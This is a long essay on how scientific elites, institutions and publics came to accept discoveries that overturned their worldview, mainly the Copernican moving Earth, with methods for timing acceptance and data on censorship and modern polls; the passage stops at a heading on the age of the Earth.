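# How long elites and publics took to accept discoveries that overturned their worldview

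## What counts as acceptance and how it can be timed

Some scientific findings contradict what a society believes about its place in the world, and four of them have histories long enough to study. In 1500 most educated Europeans believed that the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe, that it was a few thousand years old, that God had made each kind of living thing separately, and that the Bible was a trustworthy record of these events. Astronomers later showed that the Earth moves. Geologists discovered deep time, an age for the Earth vastly greater than any chronology based on the Bible allows. Biologists established common descent, the descent of living species from shared ancestors. Scholars who studied the Bible like any other ancient text concluded that many people had written and revised it over centuries. None of these conclusions spread at once, and some are still spreading.

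An acceptance lag is the time from a stated starting point until a stated share of a stated group believes the finding. When writers give very different figures for the same discovery, they have often just chosen different starting points, shares, or groups.

### Overturning a worldview

A finding overturns a worldview when it contradicts beliefs about humanity's place, its origin or the authorities it trusts on such matters, and when people outside the field hold those beliefs and care about them. Plate tectonics doesn't qualify because, although geologists had to rebuild their subject around the idea that continents move, few other people had a strong stake in whether they did.

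Scholars have differed on whether a scientific revolution must affect people outside the field. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) recounts, the historian Herbert Butterfield expected a revolution to have broad social effects. Thomas Kuhn, whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made the subject famous, kept that criterion in his early work on Copernicus but later dropped it. He came to hold that a revolution could take place inside a subspecialty so small that scientists in neighbouring fields of the same science noticed only ordinary progress.

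The best-known explanation of why certain findings provoke outsiders is psychological. Freud (1920), in *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, argued that the obstacle is "affective", a matter of feeling rather than understanding. He wrote that science had wounded human self-love three times: Copernicus removed humanity from the centre, Darwin put it among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self does not even govern its own mind. The argument favoured Freud, because it made any rejection of psychoanalysis count as evidence for it. It also leaves out authority. An Earth older than six thousand years does not obviously threaten human dignity, but it did threaten many believers' trust in the Bible and the people who taught from it.

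### Four audiences

Specialists work in the field and can judge the evidence for themselves. Other educated people (physicians, lawyers, scholars in unrelated subjects) read about a finding and usually take the specialists' word for it. Institutions such as churches, schools and censors decide what others may print and what they must learn. The general public hears about the finding last, mostly from teachers, preachers or newspapers.

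These groups can accept a discovery generations apart, and in different ways. An institution accepts it through what it forbids, permits or requires, rather than through belief in the ordinary sense, and the date is usually recorded. Institutional acceptance is therefore the easiest kind to time, but it is an unreliable guide to the other kinds, because a church may drop an objection long after its educated members have, or long before its congregations do. The "elite" includes the specialists in a field as well as the scholars, clergy and officials who control teaching and printing, and in all four histories some of these people disagreed with one another.

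Standard tests for a scientific revolution measure only part of acceptance. The historian I. B. Cohen proposed four, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The scientists involved must see themselves as revolutionaries, and their contemporaries must agree; documentary histories must treat the episode as a revolution; later historians and philosophers must agree; and so must later scientists in the field. Cohen wanted to stop historians from labelling people revolutionaries in hindsight when they had no idea they were overturning anything. The tests do that, and they are strict enough to exclude Copernicus, whose work few people noticed for half a century. But a finding could pass all four while most of the population had never heard of it.

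### Using, professing and believing

People can calculate with a theory they think false or teach one they doubt. In 1975 the historian Robert Westman complained that "acceptance" might mean using a hypothesis provisionally without committing to its truth, believing some parts of a theory but not others, or believing all of it without wanting to do research on it. *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates on Scientific Change?* (2017) quotes his complaint and responds with three definitions. A community accepts a theory when it considers the theory the best available description of its subject, without necessarily thinking it absolutely true. It uses a theory when it finds it an adequate practical tool, and pursues a theory when it thinks the theory worth developing.

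People can use or pursue a theory without accepting it. Astronomers around 1400 accepted a model of the heavens in which each planet rode on nested solid orbs, but they computed planetary positions with more elaborate models that they did not take as true descriptions. Electrical engineers still use Ohm's law where Maxwell's equations would be more exact. Many physicists pursue string theory, although the field as a whole does not accept it. According to the paper, notable people pursued sun-centred astronomy throughout the seventeenth century, but it was accepted only towards the end of the century. A historian who treats use or pursuit as acceptance will therefore date acceptance too early, in this case by several decades.

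People may also take different stances towards different parts of a theory, so they can compromise by accepting the new evidence while keeping the core of their old belief. A survey that offers only two answers will misclassify people with such views about half the time.

Those definitions concern scientists who can speak freely. When a censor, an employer or a congregation is listening, what people profess also differs from what they believe. A scholar under threat professes less than he believes, and a pupil who wants to pass an examination may profess more. Strictly, an acceptance lag is a delay in belief, but most of the surviving evidence shows only what people professed or which ideas they used.

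### When to start the clock and when to stop it

The measured lag for continental drift depends heavily on the starting point. *The Anna Karenina principle* (Bornmann and Marx, 2011) gives the main dates. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. Measurements of magnetism in old rocks began to support this in the mid-1950s. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor as the result of new crust spreading outwards, and geologists generally accepted plate tectonics by around 1970. The lag is about 58 years from the proposal, 15 from the first strong new evidence, and 7 from the 1963 paper.

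People like to quote the longest of these figures, but it is a little unfair to the geologists. Wegener had no workable mechanism. The tidal forces he suggested are far too weak to shift a continent, so doubt was reasonable for much of that half-century. Bornmann and Marx make the general point that a science which adopted every new framework would never settle long enough to get anything done. Measuring from the proposal therefore includes justified caution as well as stubbornness. The result also depends on who is credited with the proposal. Freud noted that Aristarchus of Samos had the Earth circling the Sun in the third century BC, and measuring from then would give a delay of nearly two thousand years.

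The alternative is to start timing from the decisive evidence, meaning the observation or result after which most specialists no longer thought the rival view defensible. This is fairer, but it defines the starting point by specialists' opinion, so their own lag will be short more or less automatically. The measure is more informative about other audiences, who had the same evidence available and took longer. The decisive moment is also not always easy to identify. For the Big Bang, one could choose the receding galaxies of 1929, the background radiation that Penzias and Wilson detected in 1965, or the satellite measurements of the 1990s that Bornmann and Marx treat as the final confirmation. They quote the historians Kragh and Smith as saying that most discoveries are long, messy processes that involve many participants and cannot be pinned to a single time and place.

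Timing acceptance also requires choosing an end point. Acceptance by half of a group is a natural choice, since doubters are in the minority from then on. Acceptance by nine tenths is closer to what people mean when they call a question settled. The two points can be decades apart, so it helps to know roughly how acceptance spread between them.

### The S-shaped curve

New beliefs, like new technologies, often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

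p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of the group that accepts the finding in year t, t0 is the year in which the share reaches half, and k sets how steep the rise is. The curve follows from assuming that the share grows each year in proportion to p(1 - p), the share of believers multiplied by the share of doubters. Growth is therefore slow at first, when there are few believers to persuade the rest, and slow again near the end, when few doubters remain.

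Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 - p)) = k(t - t0), which turns the curve into a straight line and makes k easy to find. Suppose acceptance rises from 25% to 50% in ten years. The left-hand side then rises from ln(1/3), about -1.10, to ln(1), which is 0, so k is about 0.11 per year. Going from a small minority of 10% to a near-consensus of 90% means going from -2.20 to +2.20, a rise of about 4.4, which takes 40 years at the same rate.

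On the same curve, the time to acceptance depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the proposal comes in year 0, the decisive evidence in year 20, when a quarter of the group already agrees, and the halfway point in year 30. Reaching the halfway point then takes 30 years counted from the proposal, but 10 counted from the decisive evidence.

| Clock starts at | Until half the group accepts | Until nine tenths accept |
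|---|---|---|
| The proposal (year 0) | 30 years | 50 years |
| The decisive evidence (year 20) | 10 years | 30 years |

One author could put the lag in this history at ten years and another at fifty, and both would be correct.

The logistic curve is convenient but can mislead badly. It assumes that everyone eventually accepts the discovery, but real groups sometimes stop at a plateau, and this is hard to see in early data. The two readings in the example, 25% and then 50% ten years later, fit a curve that levels off at 60% equally well. After another decade the first curve is at 75% and the second at about 58%, and the second never reaches 90%. The formula also can't represent a reversal, in which a church, a party or a government persuades people to return to the older view, because a logistic curve with a positive k only rises. A mixed population may not fit the curve either. If city-dwellers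 accept the discovery early and villagers late, the national figure may rise, stall and rise again, even though each group follows an ordinary logistic curve.

Small errors in the data also change the estimate. If the first reading should have been 28%, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 47 years; if it should have been 22%, it takes about 35. Three percentage points is a normal margin of error for a modern poll, and historical counts are much rougher.

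### What the evidence records, and what it leaves out

For the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, historians mostly work from lists of named people who endorsed a theory in print or in a surviving letter. These lists can show that someone accepted a theory by a certain date, but they are a poor guide to what share of people did, because nobody knows how many contemporaries left no record of their views. Notes in the margins of books help a little. They show which chapters an owner worked through and sometimes what he thought of them, though a reader who worked through the calculations may have wanted only to use them, without accepting the theory.

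Textbooks record what institutions thought fit to teach, usually with a delay, because publishers reprint old editions and teachers reuse old notes. Private letters are closer to what people believed than anything written for publication, but most letters are lost unless their writers were eminent. From the eighteenth century, and much more so in the nineteenth, newspapers and magazines show what editors expected their readers to tolerate or enjoy. Pollsters began to question representative samples of a national public only in the 1930s, so any earlier figure for public belief is inferred from what a literate minority wrote down. Polls are also imperfect, because answers shift with the wording of the question and people tell an interviewer what they are willing to say they believe.

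A larger bias affects every period, because historians study the reception of findings that were eventually accepted. Bornmann and Marx quote a warning from the marketing researcher Steven Shugan, who called this the "Anna Karenina bias". If survivors all share whatever survival requires, one cannot learn what made the difference by looking only at survivors. The remedy is to study failures as well, which Bornmann and Marx do not really do. They list eleven conditions for a scientific breakthrough, among them independent evidence, correct predictions and a catchy name, and illustrate them with cosmology, plate tectonics and quantum physics, all of which succeeded. Without failed theories for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a catchy name helped a theory gain acceptance.

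The bias has at least two effects on acceptance lags. First, it makes resistance look foolish, because people have forgotten the many times specialists were right to resist a bad idea. Freud's essay, for example, compared the hostility to his theory with the hostility to Copernicus and Darwin, as though this were evidence that his theory was also true. Academic psychology has since largely abandoned the libido theory he was defending. Second, the bias makes lags look too short. A true finding that most people still reject has no completed lag to enter in the table, so an average over completed cases leaves out the slowest ones.

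### Planck's principle

A rising acceptance curve does not show why acceptance rose. Max Planck, the German physicist whose work in 1900 opened the way to quantum theory, claimed that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and younger scientists grow up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. This claim is now called Planck's principle. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both cited it in arguing that evidence and logic alone do not decide scientific revolutions.

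Max Planck's remark about how new scientific truths triumph is milder in German than in the common English translation. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Max Planck* prints both. The English begins, "A new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but the German includes *pflegt* ("tends to"), which limits the claim to what usually happens. Planck also wrote of opponents being convinced and then declaring themselves corrected. These are separate events, and the second is probably rarer.

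A group's beliefs can change through conversion, in which living members change their minds, or through cohort replacement, in which older members die or leave and younger ones enter with different beliefs. Replacement can reverse a group's view without anyone changing position. Both processes can produce an S-shaped curve, so telling them apart requires following individuals, or at least people born in the same years, over time. However good the evidence is, replacement can go no faster than people retire and die, a limit that conversion does not have. Replacement also depends heavily on what the young learn at school.

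Planck was writing from experience, but that experience does not fit his principle neatly. In *A Scientific Autobiography* he describes a long dispute that grew out of his doctoral work of 1879. He held that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one differs fundamentally from a weight falling to the ground, because nothing can completely undo the heat transfer. Wilhelm Ostwald, Ernst Mach and other leading figures thought the two processes were analogous. "All my sound arguments fell on deaf ears", Planck recalled. His view did prevail, but through Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory, which reached the same conclusion from a different direction, and Planck judged his own part in the struggle to have been superfluous. To test his principle against this case, one would need to know whether Boltzmann's argument persuaded the physicists who had ignored Planck or only their students, which an anecdote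 cannot establish.

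## The moving Earth, from Copernicus to modern polls

Nicolaus Copernicus, a canon at Frombork cathedral on the Baltic coast, published *On the Revolutions* in 1543, the year he died. He proposed that the Earth spins once a day and circles the Sun once a year. For fourteen centuries, astronomers had used versions of the system of Ptolemy of Alexandria, in which the Earth stood still and everything else moved around it. Over the next half-century, astronomers bought Copernicus's book, wrote notes in its margins and calculated with its numbers, but very few came to believe its main claim.

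### The ten believers

In 1980 the historian Robert Westman listed the ten people he could identify who had adopted the idea of a moving Earth before 1600. Four were German-speaking mathematicians: Michael Maestlin, Christoph Rothmann, Johannes Kepler and Georg Joachim Rheticus, who had helped Copernicus publish. Giordano Bruno and Galileo Galilei were Italian, and Thomas Digges and Thomas Harriot were English. The other two were Diego de Zúñiga, a Spanish friar, and Simon Stevin, a mathematician from Bruges who tutored the Prince of Orange.

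The list is short partly because the test is strict. Tredwell and Barker (2004), in *Copernicus' First Friends*, rechecked Westman's names and counted a person as a Copernican only if he thought the Earth physically moved. Earlier historians had often counted anyone who praised Copernicus. Tredwell and Barker add Gemma Frisius, a physician at Louvain, who wrote in 1555 that Copernicus had demonstrated the true causes of the planets' motions. They also add William Gilbert, the English investigator of magnetism, as a probable case. He argued in print that the Earth spins but never said whether it circles the Sun. They do not survey Harriot, who published none of his astronomy and whose papers are scattered across several collections. Others may have kept quiet too, so ten is a minimum.

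Not all ten stayed convinced. Rothmann defended Copernicus in a letter of 1588, visited the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, and by about 1590 seems to have gone back to believing the Earth was stationary. Zúñiga endorsed the moving Earth in a 1584 commentary on the Book of Job but rejected it in a 1596 physics textbook, arguing that a spinning Earth would leave birds and clouds behind. Rheticus published nothing more in defence of the moving Earth after his first account of 1540, and died in 1574. Digges died in 1595, and the Roman authorities burned Bruno in February 1600. By the end of 1600, only Maestlin, Stevin, Harriot, Kepler and Galileo were alive and, as far as anyone can tell, still persuaded.

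They were persuaded mostly by a better explanation of facts that everyone already knew. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every couple of years it stops, moves backward for some weeks and then resumes. Ptolemy reproduced these loops by mounting each planet on a small circle, an epicycle, which rode on a larger one. He had to tie the timing of every epicycle to the Sun but could not explain why. If the Earth moves, a slower planet appears to move backward when the Earth overtakes it. In Copernicus's arrangement, planets also move more slowly the farther they are from the Sun. Maestlin calculated that if the heavens turned each day instead of the Earth, a star would have to cover 1,200 German miles in a second.

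### Using the mathematics without moving the Earth

In Ptolemy's system, a planet's circle turned at a steady rate only when measured from an off-centre point, the equant. Many astronomers thought this violated the principle that heavenly motions are uniform, and Copernicus's book showed how to do without the equant. Most sixteenth-century astronomers regarded this as his big achievement, according to the historian Owen Gingerich, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolaus Copernicus* quotes. They could adopt the improvement without accepting that the Earth moves.

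Erasmus Reinhold did so at Wittenberg, the Lutheran university where Rheticus also taught. In 1551 he published the *Prutenic Tables*, planetary tables based on Copernicus's models. They were hardly more accurate overall than the older tables, but they better predicted the meeting of Jupiter and Saturn in 1563, and astronomers widely adopted them. Reinhold's successor Caspar Peucer taught Copernicus's figures for the distances of the Sun and Moon in a textbook that also argued on mathematical, physical and religious grounds that the Earth stands still. Westman named this attitude the "Wittenberg Interpretation". Christoph Clavius, the leading Jesuit astronomer, took much the same approach.

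Andreas Osiander, the Lutheran minister who oversaw the printing of Copernicus's book, added an unsigned preface in which he told readers that astronomers' hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable". Rheticus crossed the preface out in his own copy, but readers who did not know who had written it could suppose that Copernicus meant only to offer a method of calculation.

Evidence from teaching can also understate acceptance. Maestlin was a convinced Copernican, but he taught Ptolemy's system to his classes at Tübingen and published a textbook with a central Earth. He explained Copernicus's system to some of his students, including Kepler. A historian working only from textbooks would wrongly count Maestlin as a supporter of Ptolemy.

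### Why waiting was reasonable

If the Earth travels around the Sun, an observer looks at the stars from opposite sides of the orbit every six months, and the nearer stars should appear to sway. Nobody could see them do so. Astronomers define a star's parallax, p, as half of this yearly swing, which equals the angle between the Earth and the Sun as seen from the star. With p in arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), the distance in units of the Earth-Sun distance is

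d = 1/tan(p) ≈ 206,265/p

Tycho Brahe had the best instruments of the age and could measure to about one arcminute. Since he detected no parallax that large, any Copernican had to put the stars beyond about 3,400 Earth-Sun distances. Saturn, the outermost planet then known, is at about 9.5. The Copernican universe therefore contained an empty gap more than 350 times as deep as the whole planetary system, and nobody could suggest a purpose for it.

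The gap was real and much larger than that. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni at about 0.31 arcseconds, which puts the star about 660,000 times as far away as the Sun. The sway Tycho had looked for was nearly 200 times too small for him to see.

A second objection followed from the first. Stars look like small discs, and Tycho estimated that a middling one appeared about an arcminute across. A star whose apparent width equals its parallax is as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and for the same apparent width, a smaller parallax means a wider star. If the parallax was at most one arcminute, an ordinary star therefore had to be at least as wide as that distance, which is more than a hundred times the width of the Sun. Tycho found this absurd. Rothmann, still a Copernican at that point, answered that a great king deserves a great palace and that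 no size is too large for an infinite God.

Even with telescopes, astronomers still calculated that the stars had to be gigantic if the Earth moved. In the mid-seventeenth century, the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured the stars through a telescope and found that they looked smaller than Tycho had thought. But a telescope could also have revealed a smaller parallax, and no one had found any, so the stars had to be even farther away than Tycho's measurements had implied. The discs that astronomers measured were an illusion. Light waves spread slightly as they pass through the opening of an eye or a telescope, so a point of light looks like a small disc. George Airy worked out the theory in the 1830s, at about the time Bessel found the parallax.

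There was also no physics for a moving Earth. Every university taught Aristotle's account, in which heavy matter moves towards the centre of the universe and the heavens are made of a special substance that naturally moves in circles. Copernicus moved the Earth away from the centre without explaining why stones should still fall towards it. Tycho could not imagine what would drive "that hulking, lazy body, unfit for motion". Riccioli added that a spinning Earth should deflect cannonballs and falling weights, which nobody had observed. It does deflect them, but so slightly that nobody detected the effect in falling bodies until Ferdinand Reich did in the 1830s.

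Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus* concludes from this that the doubters had respectable science on their side. It is right about their arguments, but they may also have had other motives. Tycho thought that a moving Earth contradicted the Bible, and Peucer had a list of scriptural objections by the early 1550s. When someone had both physical and religious reasons to reject a moving Earth, it is hard to say how long either alone would have kept him from accepting it.

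### Tycho's compromise

In 1588 Tycho published his own system. In it, the five planets circle the Sun, and the Sun, Moon and stars circle a motionless Earth.

Tycho's system is an unusually good compromise because, for the planets, it is geometrically the same as Copernicus's. The distances and directions between the Sun, the Earth and the planets are the same at every moment, whether one treats the Sun or the Earth as fixed. Tycho could therefore keep Copernicus's account of the planets' backward loops. He needed no physics for a moving Earth and expected no parallax, so he could place the stars just beyond Saturn and keep them to a sensible size.

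Tycho did have to give up the belief, held by most astronomers, that solid spheres carried the planets, because in his system the path of Mars crosses the path of the Sun. He decided that the heavens were fluid. He may have got the idea from Rothmann, whose work on the comet of 1585 had also suggested this. Kepler later needed fluid heavens too, because a planet can move in an ellipse only if no sphere holds it to a circle.

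### From the telescope to the aberration of starlight

Galileo turned a telescope on the sky in 1609 and published his first results in 1610. He found mountains on the Moon, which made the heavens look more like the Earth, and four moons circling Jupiter, which showed that not everything goes round a single centre. Soon afterwards he saw that Venus passes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This ruled out Ptolemy's system, in which Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun and can never look full. The phases fitted Tycho's system as well as Copernicus's, so astronomers still had to choose between those two.

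Kepler gave astronomers a practical reason to accept that the Earth moves. He had found that the planets move in ellipses, and he used this discovery and Tycho's observations to compile the *Rudolphine Tables*, published in 1627. Four years later, in Paris, Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun. Kepler's prediction was out by a fraction of a degree, while tables based on Copernicus's own models were out by several degrees. A follower of Tycho could have adapted Kepler's ellipses to a stationary Earth without losing accuracy. But Kepler had found them by treating the Sun as the source of a force that pushes the planets, which made little sense if the Sun went round the Earth.

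Isaac Newton supplied the missing physics in 1687. In his theory every body attracts every other, and two bodies circle their common centre of mass. The Sun is many thousand times heavier than the Earth, so that centre lies very near the Sun and the Earth does nearly all the moving, which is incompatible with Tycho's system. Nothing needs to push the Earth along, because a moving body keeps moving unless a force acts on it.

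James Bradley reported the first direct sign of the Earth's motion in 1729. He had been looking for parallax but found that stars shift by about 20 arcseconds over the year, whatever their distance and in the wrong direction for parallax. He realised that the Earth's speed was the cause. Rain that falls straight down seems to slant towards a person walking through it, and starlight seems to slant towards a moving telescope in the same way. The Earth travels at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which tilts the light by a ten-thousandth of a radian, or 20.6 arcseconds. If the Earth were stationary, every star would have to move in step, once a year, by the same angle to produce the shifts Bradley saw.

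### When most astronomers agreed

Most astronomers had accepted the Earth's motion well before 1729, but historians can date the change only to within several decades. Thomas Kuhn gave an early estimate in *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), writing that an important astronomer who was not a Copernican was hard to find by the middle of the seventeenth century and impossible to find by its end. Riccioli, who was as important as any astronomer in Italy, is an exception to the mid-century claim, because in 1651 he weighed the arguments at great length and decided against Copernicus. According to *Scientific American*, a "growing majority" of scientists were Copernicans by 1674, when Robert Hooke of the Royal Society conceded that nobody had yet found "a certain manifestation either of the one or the other". Historians who use the previous section's distinction between accepting a theory and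 pursuing it date acceptance to near the end of the century.

Those estimates refer mainly to northern Europe. In England, Copernicans probably became the majority in the 1660s or 1670s, since almost every notable astronomer in the early Royal Society was one. The Dutch Republic perhaps reached that point a little earlier. The date is harder to fix for France. René Descartes withheld a book when he heard of Galileo's condemnation, and in 1644 he published a cosmology in which the Earth is technically at rest within a whirlpool of matter that carries it around the Sun. By the 1680s French writers were discussing the moving Earth openly.

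In Italy and Spain the law prevented astronomers from saying what they thought, so their books cannot show when most of them accepted the Earth's motion. The Spanish naval officer Jorge Juan had to present it as a hypothesis in 1748, although he had just helped to measure the shape of the planet on Newtonian principles. His open defence of it appeared only in 1774, the year after his death. The 26-year delay reflects a change in what Spaniards could print, since Juan's own opinion had hardly changed.

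### The Church's ban and its slow removal

The Catholic Church had no official view of Copernicus's ideas for seventy years. Pope Clement VII heard a talk on them in 1533 and gave the speaker a rare manuscript. One papal adviser meant to have Copernicus's book condemned, but he died in 1546 before he could do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the accusations against Bruno covered a great deal of theology, and his support for Copernicus was not what condemned him.

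The policy changed in 1616, after Galileo's campaign had made the question public and some Catholics had begun to reinterpret the Bible to fit a moving Earth. Theologians advising the Inquisition called the idea of a central Sun philosophically foolish and formally heretical. The cardinals in charge of the *Index of Prohibited Books* published a milder decree, which called the doctrine false and contrary to Scripture. They suspended Copernicus's book, along with Zúñiga's commentary on Job, "until corrected". In 1620 they issued the corrections to Copernicus, which turned assertions into hypotheses in a handful of passages. Finocchiaro prints both the decree and the corrections in *Retrying Galileo*. Gingerich examined nearly all the surviving copies of Copernicus's book and found that owners in Italy had corrected more than half of theirs, while owners in other Catholic countries had left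 most of theirs unchanged.

The Church treated Galileo more harshly than it treated Copernicus's book. *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism* (Kelly, 2026) argues that Galileo had never asserted before 1616 that the theory was true, and that he was just as careful not to in his *Dialogue* of 1632. The Inquisition tried him anyway in 1633 and made him renounce the theory.

The Church withdrew its ban in stages, over almost eighty years. In 1758 it dropped the general prohibition on books that teach the Earth's motion, but kept works by Copernicus, Galileo and Kepler on its list of banned books by name. In 1820 the chief censor in Rome refused to license an astronomy textbook by Giuseppe Settele, a priest who taught at the city's university, because it treated the motion as a fact. The Inquisition overruled the censor, and in 1822 it ordered that such books could appear. The 1835 edition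 of the list was the first to omit the named works. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) gives 1846 for Copernicus's removal, but 1835 is the usual date. By that date, the Church gave up its objection three years before Bessel measured a stellar parallax, the evidence Tycho had found missing when he argued against a moving Earth.

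### Protestant and Catholic universities

Protestant churches also opposed the idea of a moving Earth at first. They relied more on the literal text of the Bible, so they had, if anything, more reason to object, but they were less able to suppress the idea. *Calvinist Copernicans* (Vermij, 2002) traces the dispute in the Dutch Republic, where it became entangled with Descartes's philosophy and split the Reformed Church. Followers of the Utrecht theologian Gisbertus Voetius took the matter to the regional synods. A pamphlet war peaked in 1656, when the government of Holland told theologians and philosophers to keep to their own subjects. Dutch professors could continue teaching Copernicus's theory, although their colleagues in theology denounced him.

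Jesuit colleges, which educated much of the Catholic elite, taught astronomy well and used the telescope, but after 1616 they could not present the moving Earth as true, which made Tycho's system the natural choice. In *The Counter-Reformation, Science, and Long-Term Growth*, Cabello (2024) finds that Catholic and Protestant universities continued to employ scientists at similar rates, but that the quality of Catholic research, as far as he can measure it, declined.

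For his main evidence, Cabello used biographies from Wikidata, an online database, to count how many notable scientists were alive per head of population in each city. Cities that stayed Catholic and cities that turned Protestant followed similar trends until Catholic authorities began to enforce conformity, after which the Catholic cities fell behind. His most persuasive comparison is within the Dutch-speaking Low Countries. After the revolt of 1566, the accidents of war split a fairly uniform region into a Protestant north and a Spanish south, and the number of scientists dropped on the southern side of the new border. In the strictest Catholic territories, the fall was steepest among the most famous researchers, especially after Galileo's condemnation. The measure of fame is the weak point, because it depends on things like the length of a person's Wikipedia page and so reflects what later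 readers found interesting. Cabello also acknowledges that most historians of the subject doubt that the Counter-Reformation did science much harm.

### What censorship did to Italian scholarship

Blasutto and de la Croix studied nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They looked each one up in WorldCat, a combined catalogue of libraries around the world, and used the number of publications listed there, including later editions, as a measure of quality. They then checked the names against the lists of forbidden books. Their figures show Italy losing a large lead:

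| Period | Median publications per scholar, Italy | Same, all Europe | Same, Britain and Ireland | Italian scholars with a censored work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 27 | 15 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 53 | 77 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 61 | 146 | 8% |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 59 | 210 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 51 | 137 | 5% |

The first full Roman *Index* dates from 1559, so the Church censored the earliest authors only after their deaths. Early on, the censored authors were far more productive than the rest. The gap narrowed later, as one would expect if talented people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it.

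Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to explain the decline. Each generation of authors learns from the books it can find and writes new ones, and printers choose between conformist and non-conformist work based on its quality and price. Censorship removes some non-conformist books from circulation, so the next generation has fewer good ones to learn from and fewer printers find such work worthwhile. The model fits the data when censors remove 18% of non-conformist books. That was enough to cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52% around 1500 to 29% around 1700. About half of the effect came from the missing books and half from people choosing safer work.

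They estimate that without censorship, the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher. For the median scholar of 1680–1749, who had 27 publications, a 43% higher log would correspond to roughly 110 publications, because the natural log of 27 is 3.3 and raising it by 43% gives about 4.7. If Italian incomes had held steady instead of falling by a fifth, the average log would have been only 12% higher.

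*Science under Inquisition*, by Dewitte et al., uses data on notable people instead of books and arrives at a smaller figure. It estimates that the Inquisition depressed Italian science by about 24%, because scientists left and there were fewer masters to train the next generation. The two results measure different things, so they need not agree. Both cover censorship and persecution in general, and the ban on a moving Earth was a small part of that. Blasutto and de la Croix's estimate also depends on how accurately they describe the behavior of authors and printers. I would trust the direction of the effect more than either estimate of its size.

 

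### Almanacs, popular books and the public

English readers could learn about the moving Earth from a cheap almanac as early as 1576. That year Thomas Digges published a new edition of his father's popular handbook of weather lore and tables, and added an appendix with a loose translation of parts of Book I of Copernicus's *De revolutionibus*. His diagram showed the Sun at the centre and stars scattered outward without limit, which went further than Copernicus had. It is not known how many buyers read the appendix.

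Almanacs later became one of the main ways ordinary people encountered astronomy. English printers sold about 400,000 a year in the 1660s, and Vincent Wing, who compiled one of the most popular, was a Copernican. Wealthier readers had Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686), in which a philosopher explains the Copernican system to a marquise on evening walks in her garden. Historians can tell from such books that the idea was circulating, but not what share of villagers believed it.

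Since 1988, American pollsters have regularly asked people whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun goes around the Earth. According to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020), 73% answered correctly in 1988 and 72% in 2018, and the surveys in between ranged from 71% to 76%. Pollsters in other countries have asked much the same question, and the National Science Board's *Percentage of correct answers to factual knowledge questions* (2018) collects several of the results. The German and British figures below come from Gallup.

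| Place | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2013 | 87% |
| Israel | 2016 | 86% |
| South Korea | 2004 | 86% |
| Malaysia | 2014 | 85% |
| Germany | 1996 | 74% |
| United States | 2018 | 72% |
| India | 2004 | 70% |
| Britain | 1996 | 67% |
| European Union | 2005 | 66% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the pollsters did not all use the same wording. The European survey, Eurobarometer's *Europeans, Science & Technology*, asked whether the statement "The Sun goes around the Earth" was true or false, so people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would get it wrong. In Russia, the state pollster VCIOM found that 35% gave the wrong answer in 2022, up from 28% in 2007, according to The Jerusalem Post (2022).

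Newspapers tend to report these results as the share of people who believe the Sun circles the Earth. The Moscow Times' *Down with Galileo* (2022), for instance, gives 25% for Americans in 2014. But the American survey scores "don't know" and refusals as incorrect, so the share who answered wrongly is lower. Gallup counted undecided respondents separately in 1999 and found that 79% answered correctly and 18% incorrectly.

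Guessing, by contrast, inflates the share of correct answers, because a person with no idea has an even chance of picking the right answer from two. If all of the 18% who gave Gallup the wrong answer were guessing, about as many others guessed correctly, and only about 61% of Americans actually knew. The same calculation for Britain in 1996, where 67% were right and 19% wrong, gives 48%. These are rough lower estimates, since some people who know that the Earth moves will have misheard the question.

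Most of the wrong answers seem to reflect missing knowledge rather than resistance. In 2016 only 49% of American adults who had not finished high school answered correctly, compared with 73% of all adults, according to the National Science Board (2018). No large church or party now campaigns for a stationary Earth. Yet the American public has not reached the nine-tenths mark 475 years after Copernicus published, and results have been flat for three decades. Schools teach the fact to nearly everyone, but many people later forget it or never took it in.

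People who know that the Earth revolves around the sun may still feel some pull from the older view. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (2016) describes an experiment in which 104 younger adults (average age about 20) and 48 older adults (average age 65) judged scientific statements as fast as they could. Some statements agreed with intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", while others had the same structure but went against it, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution, genetics and mechanics.

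Participants took longer to judge the counterintuitive statements. Older adults were as accurate as younger ones, but these statements slowed them more, even though they had learned the science more than four decades earlier. Slower thinking in old age might explain some of that difference, but it would not explain why professional scientists showed the delay too. The scientists gave the right answers and presumably believed them, but they still needed a little more time to confirm a statement that contradicts what people see when they watch a sunset.

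## The age of the Earth and of humankind

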